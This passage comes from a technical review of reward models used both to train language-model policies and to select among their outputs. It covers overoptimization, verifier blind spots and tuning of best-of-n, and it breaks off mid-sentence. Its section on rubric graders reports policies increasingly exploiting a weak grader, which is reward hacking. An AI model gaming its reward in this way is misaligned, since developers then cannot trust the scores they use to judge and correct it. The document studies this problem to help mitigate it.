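In the simple model with independent, normally distributed errors, accuracy would determine the share of the possible gain that best-of-n obtains, at any n. A reward model with 70% accuracy would obtain 59% of the gain, and one with 80% accuracy would obtain 81%. Results with real reward models varied more. Wen and colleagues plotted best-of-n results for groups of proxy reward models with accuracies of roughly 70% to 80%. There was hardly any overoptimization under one choice of true reward, but under another, the true reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy.

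Whether accuracy predicted best-of-n performance better than PPO performance also depended on the test pairs. The original responses in RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models, came from several different models, and with these the correlations were 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. When the responses came from the policy's own model, the correlations were 0.64 and 0.65. A developer who tests a reward model on the policy's own outputs therefore shouldn't assume that its accuracy predicts performance in selection better than performance after training.

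Increasing the number of responses per prompt generally made the measurements more informative. With five responses, several rank correlations predicted best-of-n and PPO results about equally well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.69. Calibration error barely predicted either, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This is in tension with Shum and colleagues' conclusion that training needs calibrated scores. The experiments differ a great deal, since Wen and colleagues varied only the share of flipped labels and used ordinary preference scores, not probabilities of success. Still, their result makes it more plausible that poor separation, rather than poor calibration, ruined training with verifier B.

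RewardBench 2, a harder 2025 successor to RewardBench, tests reward models on mathematics, factual accuracy, precise instructions and safety, among other things. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, used it alongside best-of-n and GRPO. They trained reward models on web pages about mathematics, without human judgments, by cutting passages in two and teaching the models to prefer each passage's true continuation to continuations from other passages.

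Fan and colleagues trained one version of the reward model with a penalty on large scores and one without. The version without the penalty improved slightly more on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2 (16.9 points against 16.4), so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen it. But it was clearly worse at choosing among an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's solutions to GSM8K problems. Its accuracy peaked at a small n (the number of solutions to choose from), then declined until it was worse than picking a solution at random. With the penalty, accuracy rose with n and leveled off. Fan and colleagues suspect that the penalty removes spurious high scores. Shrinking all the scores without reordering them would not have changed which solution was chosen, so the penalty must have changed how the reward model ranks solutions.

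The GRPO runs included, as a control, a reward model with no reward training, which was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an untrained output for the score. The table gives the trained policies' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems. Skywork is a family of reward models trained on curated preference data.

| Reward model | MATH, 3B policy | GSM8K, 3B policy | MATH, 8B policy | GSM8K, 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
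| None (before training) | 26.8% | 78.9% | 42.3% | 87.6% |
| Untrained Qwen 7B | 39.9% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen 7B trained on web text | 42.0% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 88.6% |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9% | 83.3% | 44.7% | 88.2% |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9% | 81.9% | 46.5% | 88.4% |

Training with the untrained scorer raised the 3-billion-parameter policy's MATH score from 26.8% to 39.9%, a gain of 13.1 points, compared with 15.2 points for the trained scorer. Much of the gain evidently came from the policy and the training procedure, so a developer who saw only that rise would have wrongly thought the reward model was excellent. Reward training seems to have mattered more in selection, where the smaller reward model with the penalty beat its untrained version by over 5 points on GSM8K, each at its best n. That comparison used a different reward model from the GRPO runs, so the two figures are only loosely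 comparable.

### Code verifiers judged by two rankings

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained no policy with the code verifiers in *Aletheia*, although they report a "BoN" score and an "RL" score for each one, which makes the work look like a test of both roles. Both scores measure how well a verifier judges fixed sets of two to five programs, of which exactly one passes all the tests. The BoN score is how often the verifier picks that program. The RL score is Kendall's τ between the verifier's full ranking and a ranking by tests passed. It is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

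They avoided real training runs because these are expensive and their results depend on the policy's existing abilities as much as on the reward. They cite earlier work in which some models improved even with random rewards. The control run by Fan and colleagues shows the same problem.

The two scores mostly rose and fell together. A 14-billion-parameter verifier trained with the full recipe had the best averages, picking the right program 80.5% of the time with a τ of 0.52. Some parts of the recipe affected the two scores differently. Training only on correct judgments lowered the BoN score by about 12.6 points at every size, but the loss in τ grew with size, from 0.07 for the smallest verifiers to 0.11 for the largest. The scores also seemed to disagree for one small verifier, which chose worse than chance but ranked programs reasonably well. This was an artifact of how the scores treat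 unreadable verdicts. The verifier gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and the BoN score counts unreadable verdicts as errors, while the calculation of τ discards them.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested selection directly. A 7-billion-parameter model generated 16 solutions to each of 1,055 programming problems, and 21 verifiers each chose one solution per problem. Their results ranged from 16.6% to 24.8%, compared with 15.6% for random choice and 26.2% for a perfect verifier. The difference between two verifiers was statistically significant in 37 pairwise comparisons. Kendall's τ correctly predicted the better verifier in all 37, and the BoN score did so in 35. Two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and CodeRewardBench, did so in 92% and 78% of them.

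So the measure intended to represent training was, if anything, the better predictor of selection. This is good evidence that ranking whole sets of responses is a useful test for a selector, but not that the same measure predicts training. τ also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, and therefore the reward variance that Razin and colleagues found important.

### Verifiers for agents that use a screen

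*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does include real training runs. The paper studies agents that operate phones and computers through the graphical interface. A verifier classifies each attempt as a success or a failure, based on up to ten screenshots. The paper's verifier, AdaptRubric, retrieves a checklist for the kind of task, such as deleting something or sending a message, and then adds up to two checks specific to the instruction. The paper compares it with three earlier verifiers.

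In the training test, each verifier supplied rewards for an 8-billion-parameter agent on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks. In the selection test, the verifiers chose among recorded attempts at 113 tasks from AndroidWorld, another such set. The last two columns show how often each verifier accepted failed and successful attempts in the selection test. The acceptance rates for successful attempts follow from the accuracy, F1 and false-positive rates that Xiong and colleagues report.

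| Verifier | Success after training | Gain from best-of-8 over random choice | Failures accepted | Successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | – | – | – |
| OS-Themis | 22.2% | 8.0 points | 10.8% | 63% |
| ZeroGUI | 22.2% | 12.4 points | 15.4% | 88% |
| DigiRL | 23.1% | 8.0 points | 22.7% | 84% |
| AdaptRubric | 23.9% | 13.3 points | 11.2% | 88% |

AdaptRubric came first in both roles, but the rest of the order changed. DigiRL was second in training and tied for last in selection. The training differences are too small to conclude that false acceptances harm selection but not training. MobileWorld has 117 tasks, and the training percentages correspond to 26, 26, 27 and 28 solved tasks, so neighboring ranks differ by only one task. The reported spread of AdaptRubric's result, 0.85 points, is also equal to one task.

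The selection results are easier to interpret. These verifiers only accept or reject, and when several attempts tie, the system takes the last one. OS-Themis rarely accepts a failure but rejects more than a third of successes, which often leaves it with nothing to choose. DigiRL accepts most successes but also twice as many failures as AdaptRubric. If the agent succeeds on a hard task 10% of the time and a verifier accepts 84% of successes and 22.7% of failures, only 29% of the attempts it accepts are real successes. Accepting only 11.2% of failures would raise that share to 45%. Sampling more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes without making a passing attempt more likely to be correct.

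The two tests also used different judges: AdaptRubric ran on an 8-billion-parameter model when it supplied training rewards and on a 32-billion-parameter model when it selected outputs. The study therefore shows that one way of building a verifier can work in both roles, but it doesn't test one fixed scoring model in both.

### How much grader error training can tolerate

Two 2026 studies seem to disagree about weak graders. Both train policies on open-ended questions graded with rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, such as a warning sign that a medical answer should mention. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

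*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) used 12 selected graders to train Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Three frontier models then judged the resulting policies. Graders that agreed more with those judges did not consistently train better policies. On one medical test, a policy trained with GPT-oss-20B scored 0.37 and one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, although GPT-oss-20B agreed more closely with the judges. Training with the open-weight Gemma 4 26B achieved 95% of the available improvement on average, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than with the frontier judges.

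The paper's title is broader than its results support. The smallest policy finished well below where it started when its grader was LFM2 24B, which agreed poorly with the judges. Qwen3 8B also failed when it graded its own answers, even though it agreed moderately well with the judges. Plesner and colleagues state that they did not run a dedicated test for reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for reward hacking in a 7-billion-parameter policy. They trained it on medical and science questions, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-oss-120B). At regular checkpoints, they took the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

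With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The graders accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or merely addressed the right general topic, and they inferred claims that the answers had not made. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

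Several differences in design explain most of the conflict:

- Cheap graders are not always weak. Gemma 4 26B and GPT-oss-20B cost very little, and in the screening by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-oss-20B agreed with the panel on over 90% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini managed 83% on medical questions and 76% on science.
- The training runs of Plesner and colleagues lasted a nominal 101 steps. On HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The steps may not be the same size in the two studies, but a shorter run would have missed the decline.
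- Plesner and colleagues compared final scores, while Mahmoud and colleagues followed the gap between the grader and the panel over time. A policy can exploit its grader and still end up better than it started. The weakly graded medical policy kept three quarters of its peak improvement.

The two studies can therefore both be right. Training with a moderately inaccurate grader can improve a policy considerably, but the policy learns to exploit the grader if training goes on long enough.

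Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better grader did not solve. Judges preferred the medical policy trained with the stronger grader to the original on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only about 9% penalized mistakes or unwanted content. Plesner and colleagues scored their policies with rubrics, so their results could not have shown this kind of decline.

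Neither study used its graders for selection, where random errors don't cancel as they partly do in training. Suppose 64 responses to a prompt each meet 5 of 10 equally weighted criteria, and the grader wrongly credits each unmet criterion 20% of the time, at random. The highest-scoring response will appear to meet at least 8 criteria 98% of the time, although it is no better than the rest. An error that the grader makes on every response would not affect the choice, since it raises all the scores equally.

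### The evidence side by side

| Study | Grader | Result in training | Result in selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shum and colleagues | Early verifiers A and B | Steady improvement with A, collapse with B | Gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points |
| Shum and colleagues | Final SWE-RM | 54.8% with tests added, 51.8% with tests alone | Gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points for two agents |
| Wen and colleagues | Ten reward models with different label noise | Accuracy correlated with results at 0.61 | Accuracy correlated with results at 0.75 |
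| Fan and colleagues | Reward models trained on web text | 26.8% to 42.0% on MATH, but 39.9% with an untrained scorer | Improved with n, except that one version fell below random choice |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | 21 code verifiers | Not tested | 16.6% to 24.8%, with 15.6% for random choice |
| Xiong and colleagues | Four screen-agent verifiers | 22.2% to 23.9%, from 19.7% | Gains of 8.0 to 13.3 points over random choice |
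| Plesner and colleagues | 12 rubric graders | Some cheap graders nearly matched the best, and very weak ones did harm | Not tested |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | A weak and a strong rubric grader | Growing exploitation of the weak grader, much less of the strong one | Not tested |

Four of these seven studies used their graders, or close variants of them, both to train a policy and to choose among outputs. None tested the case a developer faces after a successful training run, in which the reward model must choose among outputs from the policy it trained. Shum et al. selected among attempts by other agents and evaluated their trained policy on single attempts. Wen et al. and Fan et al. sampled from models that had not yet been trained against the reward model, as Gao et al. had done in 2022. Xiong et al. used attempts by a different family of agents.

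## Selecting with the reward model that trained the policy

After training a policy against a reward model, a developer may want to rank the policy's outputs with that same reward model. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2021 and found that training and selection together performed barely better than selection alone. Several later systems have gained more from the combination, though most also used an outside check or kept updating the reward model.

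### The WebGPT experiments

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references. The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. Labelers then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on about 16,000 of these comparisons. Starting from the imitation policy, they trained another policy with PPO to raise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. They could apply best-of-n to either policy, with n = 4, 16 or 64.

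The table gives the human preferences for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| PPO policy against imitation policy, one answer each | People preferred PPO 58% of the time |
| Best-of-64 from the imitation policy against one answer from it | People preferred best-of-64 68% of the time |
| PPO policy against imitation policy, both with best-of-n | PPO gave no significant benefit |

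If the gains from PPO and best-of-n had been independent, they would have added up on the Bradley-Terry scale. A 58% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.32, and a 68% preference to a gap of 0.75. The sum, 1.08, corresponds to a 75% preference over a single imitation answer. But PPO's advantage disappeared once both policies used best-of-n, and Nakano and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their final systems.

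They suggest two reasons. Both methods optimize the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also makes the policy less random, so it explores fewer alternatives. They did not run experiments to separate these explanations.

They also suggest two reasons why selection alone beat reinforcement learning alone. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more websites and then judge what it found with hindsight. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, which may have made it more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning.

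### Gains that training has already taken

Selecting with the training score gives diminishing returns even if the policy keeps all its variety. Suppose training has produced a policy that behaves exactly like best-of-16 from the original policy. Best-of-16 from the new policy is then the best of 16 groups of 16, which is the same as best-of-256 from the original.

If scores follow a normal distribution, training raises the average score by 1.77 standard deviations and selection adds only another 1.06. The risk from rare flaws grows much faster than the average score. The 1-in-1,000 flaw from the earlier example reaches 1.6% of users under best-of-16 and 23% under best-of-256. A developer who counts only the 16 samples drawn at deployment would badly underestimate how strongly the system optimizes for the score.

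### Errors that training leaves behind

Training removes mistakes that the reward model penalizes and preserves or encourages those it rewards. The remaining mistakes are therefore disproportionately ones that the same reward model can't catch during selection.

Suppose 50% of a policy's answers are correct, 45% contain plain errors, and 5% contain polished errors, meaning wrong answers in confident, fluent prose. Grader A accepts all the correct answers and polished errors and rejects all the plain errors. The developer trains the policy against A, scoring accepted answers 1 and rejected answers 0. At β = 1/3, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by about 20.

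Grader B was not used in training. It accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, regardless of how they are written. In the last two rows of the table, we assume that the system samples until the grader accepts an answer.

| | Original policy | Policy trained against A |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 87.3% |
| Plain errors | 45% | 3.9% |
| Polished errors | 5% | 8.7% |
| Correct after selection by A | 90.9% | 90.9% |
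| Correct after selection by B | 81.8% | 96.9% |

Selecting outputs with A, the reward model used in training, improves the original policy by 41 points but the trained policy by less than 4. Polished errors, all of which A accepts, rose from a tenth of errors before training to more than two thirds afterwards. B is worse than A at selecting from the original policy's outputs but better at selecting from the trained policy's, because it rejects most of the errors the policy learned from training with A.

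This advantage depends on B missing different errors than A does. If B also accepted every polished error, selecting with it would give 89.2% correct answers, slightly worse than selecting with A. A second scorer, or an ensemble of scorers, helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the training score's.

*Satori-SWE* (2025), which describes a 32-billion-parameter model that writes patches for software problems, contains a real example of such an error. Reinforcement learning with only a reward model raised the number of solved problems from 137 to 171 out of 500, but the number with a syntactically valid patch fell from 427 to 404. The reward model had evidently not penalized syntax errors enough, though an ordinary parser detects them reliably with very little compute.

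Language models that check one another's answers also share mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured a verifier's usefulness as

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the earlier example of a screen agent that succeeds 10% of the time, the gain is 19 points if the verifier accepts 22.7% of failures and 35 points if it accepts only 11.2%.

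Verification helped most when the solver and verifier came from different model families and least when a model checked its own answers. In general, the more similar the two models' solutions were, the less it helped. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

Shared blind spots may not be the only cause. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models already checked their work while solving in 96% of outputs, and DeepSeek models in 73%, so a further check had less to add. The verifiers were also prompted general-purpose models, and none had supplied the solver's training reward. The result probably still applies to many reward models, because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same starting model, as Nakano and colleagues did.

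### Fewer different answers

Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate probability on a few kinds of response. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured this with a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained with GRPO to pass as many tests as possible. They reported pass@k, the probability that at least one of k programs is correct, which is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect selector.

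| Benchmark | Policy | pass@1 | pass@128 | Room for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% | 33.0 points |
| CodeContests | After training | 25.7% | 51.6% | 25.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | Before training | 21.1% | 51.0% | 29.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench | After training | 26.8% | 49.3% | 22.5 points |

After training, the most that selection could gain over a single answer on CodeContests fell by 7.1 points. Better single answers accounted for 4.6 of those points, which is a benefit. The other 2.5 came from correct programs that the trained policy had practically stopped producing, and no selector can recover them. The reward came from running tests, so a learned reward model's mistakes can't have caused this loss.

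Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found an early sign of this narrowing when they trained models on reasoning problems. With true answers as the reward, the standard deviation of response length stayed between 800 and 1,500 tokens. When the reward came from the model's own majority answers, the standard deviation fell to between 400 and 650 tokens, and pass@k later declined. They also found that a verifier's improvement over a majority vote peaked at over 5% where the sampled answers disagreed most and vanished where nearly all agreed. If training makes all 64 samples give the same answer, ranking them can't change whether the answer is right.

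### Later systems that reuse the score

In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Alibaba's Qwen team (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) got a better result than WebGPT. They trained policies of three sizes with one reward model, then used the same reward model to choose among eight solutions from each policy. The table gives average scores on seven English-language benchmarks for solutions written without a code interpreter.

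| Policy | One solution | Majority vote of 8 | Reward model's choice of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| 72 billion parameters | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

The reward model clearly remained useful after training, at least for the smaller policies. One likely reason is that it had not been the only source of reward. The training reward was

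reward = σ(0.5 × reward model score) + (1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 1

so, as with SWE-RM's combined reward, a wrong answer could never earn more than a right one. In terms of the example above, the answer check kept grader A from teaching polished errors.

For the 72-billion-parameter policy, the reward model beat a majority vote by only 0.6 points on average. On multiple-choice science and engineering questions, the reward model's choices scored 80.1, below both a single answer (80.8) and the majority vote (84.9). Yang and colleagues do not report selection from the same policies before reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of the possible gain from selection had already been captured by training.

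*Satori-SWE* follows the WebGPT design more closely, but with code. Its reward model, trained on attempts at 1,889 problems, supplied most of the policy's training reward and then chose among 5 to 50 patches from the trained policy. *Satori-SWE* reports that this selection "can become unstable as the number of samples increases". A single patch from the trained policy beat the best of 50 from a policy without reinforcement learning, the reverse of WebGPT's result. The relative value of reinforcement learning and selection therefore varies between systems.

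For its headline results, the system used tests as well as the reward model. It discarded patches that failed existing tests, ranked the rest with newly generated tests, kept the top two, and used the reward model to choose between them. With 50 patches, this raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 35.8% to 41.6%. The tests made selection less dependent on the reward model, but they were slower. With ten patches, selection by tests took 93 seconds per problem, compared with 18 seconds for the reward model.

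*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy and a critic from demonstrations, without an answer checker, then uses the critic to choose among the policy's solutions. When the critic chose among 16 solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 53.6% on a set of mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter policy scored 57.9%. Policies trained with an answer checker improved at a similar rate under the same selection strategy.

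### When the policy outgrows its reward model

A reward model learns from the outputs of whatever policies existed when the developer collected its training data. Reinforcement learning then produces a different policy, and selection picks the most extreme outputs of that policy. Both steps move the responses the reward model scores away from its training data. This is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

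The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model between rounds on outputs from the latest policy. In the example with grader A, 1,000 labeled answers from the original policy would contain 450 plain errors and 50 polished errors. The same number from the trained policy would contain 39 plain errors and 87 polished errors, so most of the errors would be the kind that A misses.

Yang and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model and improving the policy with supervised fine-tuning. They also trained the reward model on solutions from several intermediate model versions and sizes. They then kept the final reward model fixed during reinforcement learning and selection, so it was never trained on solutions from the policy whose outputs it ranked.

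A moderate difference between the outputs a verifier was trained on and those it judges may do little harm. Shum and colleagues trained verifiers on attempts by the coding agent they would later judge, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on a mixture of the two. When the verifiers chose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the success rates were 71.0%, 70.6% and 70.2%, respectively. For the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash, they were 58.6%, 58.2% and 59.6%. But neither agent had been trained against these verifiers, and an agent that had been would be more likely to produce the kinds of attempts they overrate.

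### Training a policy for later selection

A developer who knows that the deployed system will return the best of n outputs can take this into account in training. Under best-of-n, a policy that often fails but sometimes excels can be better than one that is always decent, as with the choice between prefixes in a search.

*InfAlign* adapts the training reward to the selection method. After converting scores to quantiles, using 100 responses from the original policy for each training prompt, it applies a function chosen for the deployment method to each quantile u. It then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For best-of-4, a good choice is

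transformed reward = e^(10u)

Under this function, moving a response from the 90th percentile to the top raises its reward about 55 times as much as moving it from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Training therefore concentrates on the policy's best responses, which best-of-4 is most likely to return.

In experiments with a PaLM 2 model, this improved on the best competing method's best-of-4 win rate against the original policy by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and 8% for summaries. A larger model judged the results. The functions chosen for n = 2 and n = 4 also did well at n = 32, so the developer doesn't have to know n exactly. Training that instead concentrated on the worst responses made the policy more robust to attackers who sample repeatedly until they get a harmful answer.

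The theory behind *InfAlign* uses the same score to train the policy, select its outputs and decide which output wins. It therefore fixes the mismatch between training and selection but not the errors they share. Rewarding mainly the top quantiles may make those errors matter more, since overrated responses are most common there.

Bagirov and colleagues pursue the same goal differently, by training for max@k, the expected best reward among k responses. Their method gives each response credit for the best reward in every group of k that contains it. Suppose three programs pass 100%, 50% and 0% of the tests, and k = 2. The three pairs have best rewards of 1, 1 and 0.5. Credit averaged over the three pairs is 0.67 for the best program and 0.5 for each of the other two. Ordinary training would discourage the worst program more than the middle one, but this method treats them equally because neither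 would be returned if the best program were in the group. The method improved max@k by up to 3.7 points over competing methods.

### Imitating best-of-n

A developer can also train the policy to produce answers similar to those from best-of-n with a single sample. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes from best-of-n because it fine-tunes the policy on the selected outputs instead of only returning them.

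More elaborate methods aim to match the whole best-of-n distribution. *InfAlign* points out that they amount to ordinary KL-penalized training with log u as the reward. Substituting this reward into the exponential formula gives

π_trained(y|x) ∝ π_original(y|x) × u^(1/β)

With β = 1/(n − 1), the last factor is u^(n−1), which is how best-of-n reweights the original policy. This reward is nearly optimal for a system that returns one sample, but *InfAlign* calculates that it is suboptimal if the system then applies best-of-4. The reward varies mostly among poor responses, because log u falls steeply near zero and is almost flat near the top. Imitation therefore suits developers who want to avoid the extra computation of selection at deployment. Developers who imitate best-of-n and then select again with the same score compound the optimization pressure on that score, as in the example with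 256 samples.

### Training the generator and verifier together

DeepSeek has gone furthest in combining the two roles. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier describes a proof's flaws and then scores the proof. It could have earned full reward for the right score even if it had made up the flaws, so another model, a meta-verifier, checked whether they were real.

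The verifier then supplied the reward for training a proof generator. As the generator improved, its proofs contained errors that the verifier could miss in a single reading. Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm any flaws it reported. They used the resulting labels in the next round of verifier training. In the last two rounds, this process completely replaced human labeling.

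They also trained the generator to assess its own proofs. Without this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the quality of the self-assessment at 0.24, so the generator received more reward for admitting an error than for denying it.

At deployment, the final model wrote the proofs, scored them and chose which to improve. It began with 64 proofs per problem and analyzed each one 64 times. In each round, it revised the highest-scoring proofs using these analyses, stopping when a proof passed all 64 or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the selected proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition.

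The same reward model can train a policy and then select its outputs very successfully, at least in a field where a careful reader can find and confirm specific errors. Shao and colleagues did not compare this reuse with an independent verifier, so their experiment does not show that reuse was better.

Li and colleagues also train one model in both roles, but without any human labels. When most of the model's sampled answers to a problem agree, the method treats the majority answer as correct and uses it to train the verifier. When the answers disagree, the verifier chooses which one to train on. A small bonus for unusually long or short solutions counteracts the narrowing of outputs. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@1 was 9.8 points higher and pass@16 was 18.7 points higher than with an earlier method that relied on majority votes. However, a mistake the model makes consistently will look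 like a confident majority, and the model will then learn it in both roles.

### Measuring the result

A score used to select an output can't also serve as an independent measure of that output's quality. The selected output's score is likely to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. The problem is worse when the policy was trained on the same score, because training and selection both favor responses whose scores are higher than their quality warrants.

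Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a separate "validation" reward model on different comparisons. It predicted human preferences well for best-of-n sampling from the imitation policy, but they endorsed using it only when no reinforcement learning against a reward model was involved. Separate training data may not be enough if two reward models share an architecture and a starting point.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* reports both verifier scores and mathematicians' grades. In one experiment, the generator picked the proof it scored highest out of 32, and the verifier gave these picks much higher marks than average. This is weak evidence that the proofs were better, because the generator had learned to predict that verifier's scores. The mathematicians' grades are much stronger evidence, because no step of the selection had optimized for their judgment of those proofs.

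## Limiting the damage from selection

A developer who has to select with an imperfect reward model can select less aggressively, discount the scores of unusual responses, or add other graders. Several of these remedies require true rewards for a sample of responses, because the developer can't reliably detect the reward model's errors from its scores alone.

### Weaker selection

Khalaf and colleagues use the term "inference-time reward hacking" for overoptimization by a selection method. Their definition covers methods with an adjustable strength, such as n in best-of-n, where increasing the strength raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence. When hacking occurs, the best strength is the one at which the average true reward peaks.

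They state a theorem that the average true reward either moves in one direction as the strength rises or turns exactly once. It covers methods that steadily shift probability toward higher-scoring responses, including best-of-n. They claim it for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose responses are good if their score quantile is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.999, and worthless otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good response with probability

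0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

This rises from 40% at n = 1 to 61% at n = 3, falls to 5% at n = 45, and then rises to over 99% at n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score quantile rises, for example if it improves up to a point and then declines.

Their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point:

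1. Sample responses and record the proxy score and the true reward of each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile u.
3. Find the n at which the average of true reward × (1/n + log u), taken over the responses best-of-n would return, is zero.

The average in the last step is the slope of the true reward with respect to n. HedgeTune computes this slope by reweighting the sample, without running best-of-n at every setting. For example, suppose the true reward equals u for the lower 95% of scores and is zero for the top 5%. The average true reward is then 0.50 × 0.95² = 0.45 for a single response. It peaks at 0.62 for n = 4 and drops to 0.04 for n = 64.

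HedgeTune requires the true reward of every response in its calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining these rewards once, from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge. If that model shares the original reward model's mistakes, the chosen n will be too large. The slope of the average true reward can also be zero at a low point or a minor peak, so a developer should check the average over a range of n.

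The same tuning works for two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and returns response i with probability

exp(λ·rᵢ) / ( exp(λ·r₁) + … + exp(λ·rₙ) )

At λ = 0 every response is equally likely to be chosen, and a very large λ reproduces best-of-n. With scores of 3, 1, 0 and −2 and λ = 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11%, 4% and 1%. Unlike best-of-n, this rule depends on the gaps between scores, so a response with an absurdly high score will nearly always be chosen unless the developer first converts scores to quantiles.

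When scores are converted to quantiles, soft best-of-n can waste computation. At λ = 10 and with many samples, it makes the top-scoring responses about 10 times as probable as they were before selection, as best-of-10 does. A developer who generates 64 responses and uses this setting gets roughly the protection of best-of-10 for more than six times the computation.

Best-of-Poisson draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs best-of-n with the result as n. Because μ can be any positive number, the developer can set a strength between those of best-of-1 and best-of-2. For a given average score quantile, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson is within 0.007 nats of the theoretical minimum. Ordinary best-of-n is already within about 0.02 nats, so the main benefit is finer control. Full training on the quantiles with a KL penalty would produce the policy that attains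 the minimum, so the developer can use Best-of-Poisson to preview different training strengths without training several policies.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a prompt. From about n = 50 upward, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. They also trained small proxies on labels from a larger gold model, flipping 25% of the labels in some runs, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the peak in cases where the true reward rose and then fell. When the proxy lowered the true reward from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

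Weaker selection reduces the gain when the score is accurate. In the normal model with a perfect score, cutting n from 64 to 16 reduces the gain by about a quarter. In training, a KL penalty or early stopping serves the same purpose as a smaller n.

### Choosing n from logged data

A company with a deployed product often has only one response per prompt and some sign of whether it worked. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate from such logs how well best-of-n would have done. For each logged prompt, the system draws extra responses from the policy, which need no true rewards, and computes

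estimate = predicted reward of the best-of-n response + weight × (observed reward − predicted reward of the logged response)

The prediction can come from any model, even a poor one, because the second term corrects its errors on average. The weight is the probability that best-of-n returns the logged response, divided by the probability that the policy does. It is roughly n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of the policy's responses that rank below the logged one. Ranking the logged response against the extra responses gives an estimate of u.

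At n = 8, a logged response at the 95th percentile has a weight of 5.6 and one at the median has a weight of 0.06. At n = 256, the weight is nearly zero at the 95th percentile and 198 at the 99.9th. Estimates for a large n therefore depend on a few logged responses. In a synthetic test with a deliberately inaccurate predictor, the prediction alone had an error of 0.05 at n = 8 and 0.37 at n = 256. The correction reduced both errors to 0.003 or less, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide at n = 8 and 0.46 wide at n = 256.

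Picking the n with the highest estimate would invite the optimizer's curse again, this time among values of n. Schweisthal and colleagues offer a safer rule:
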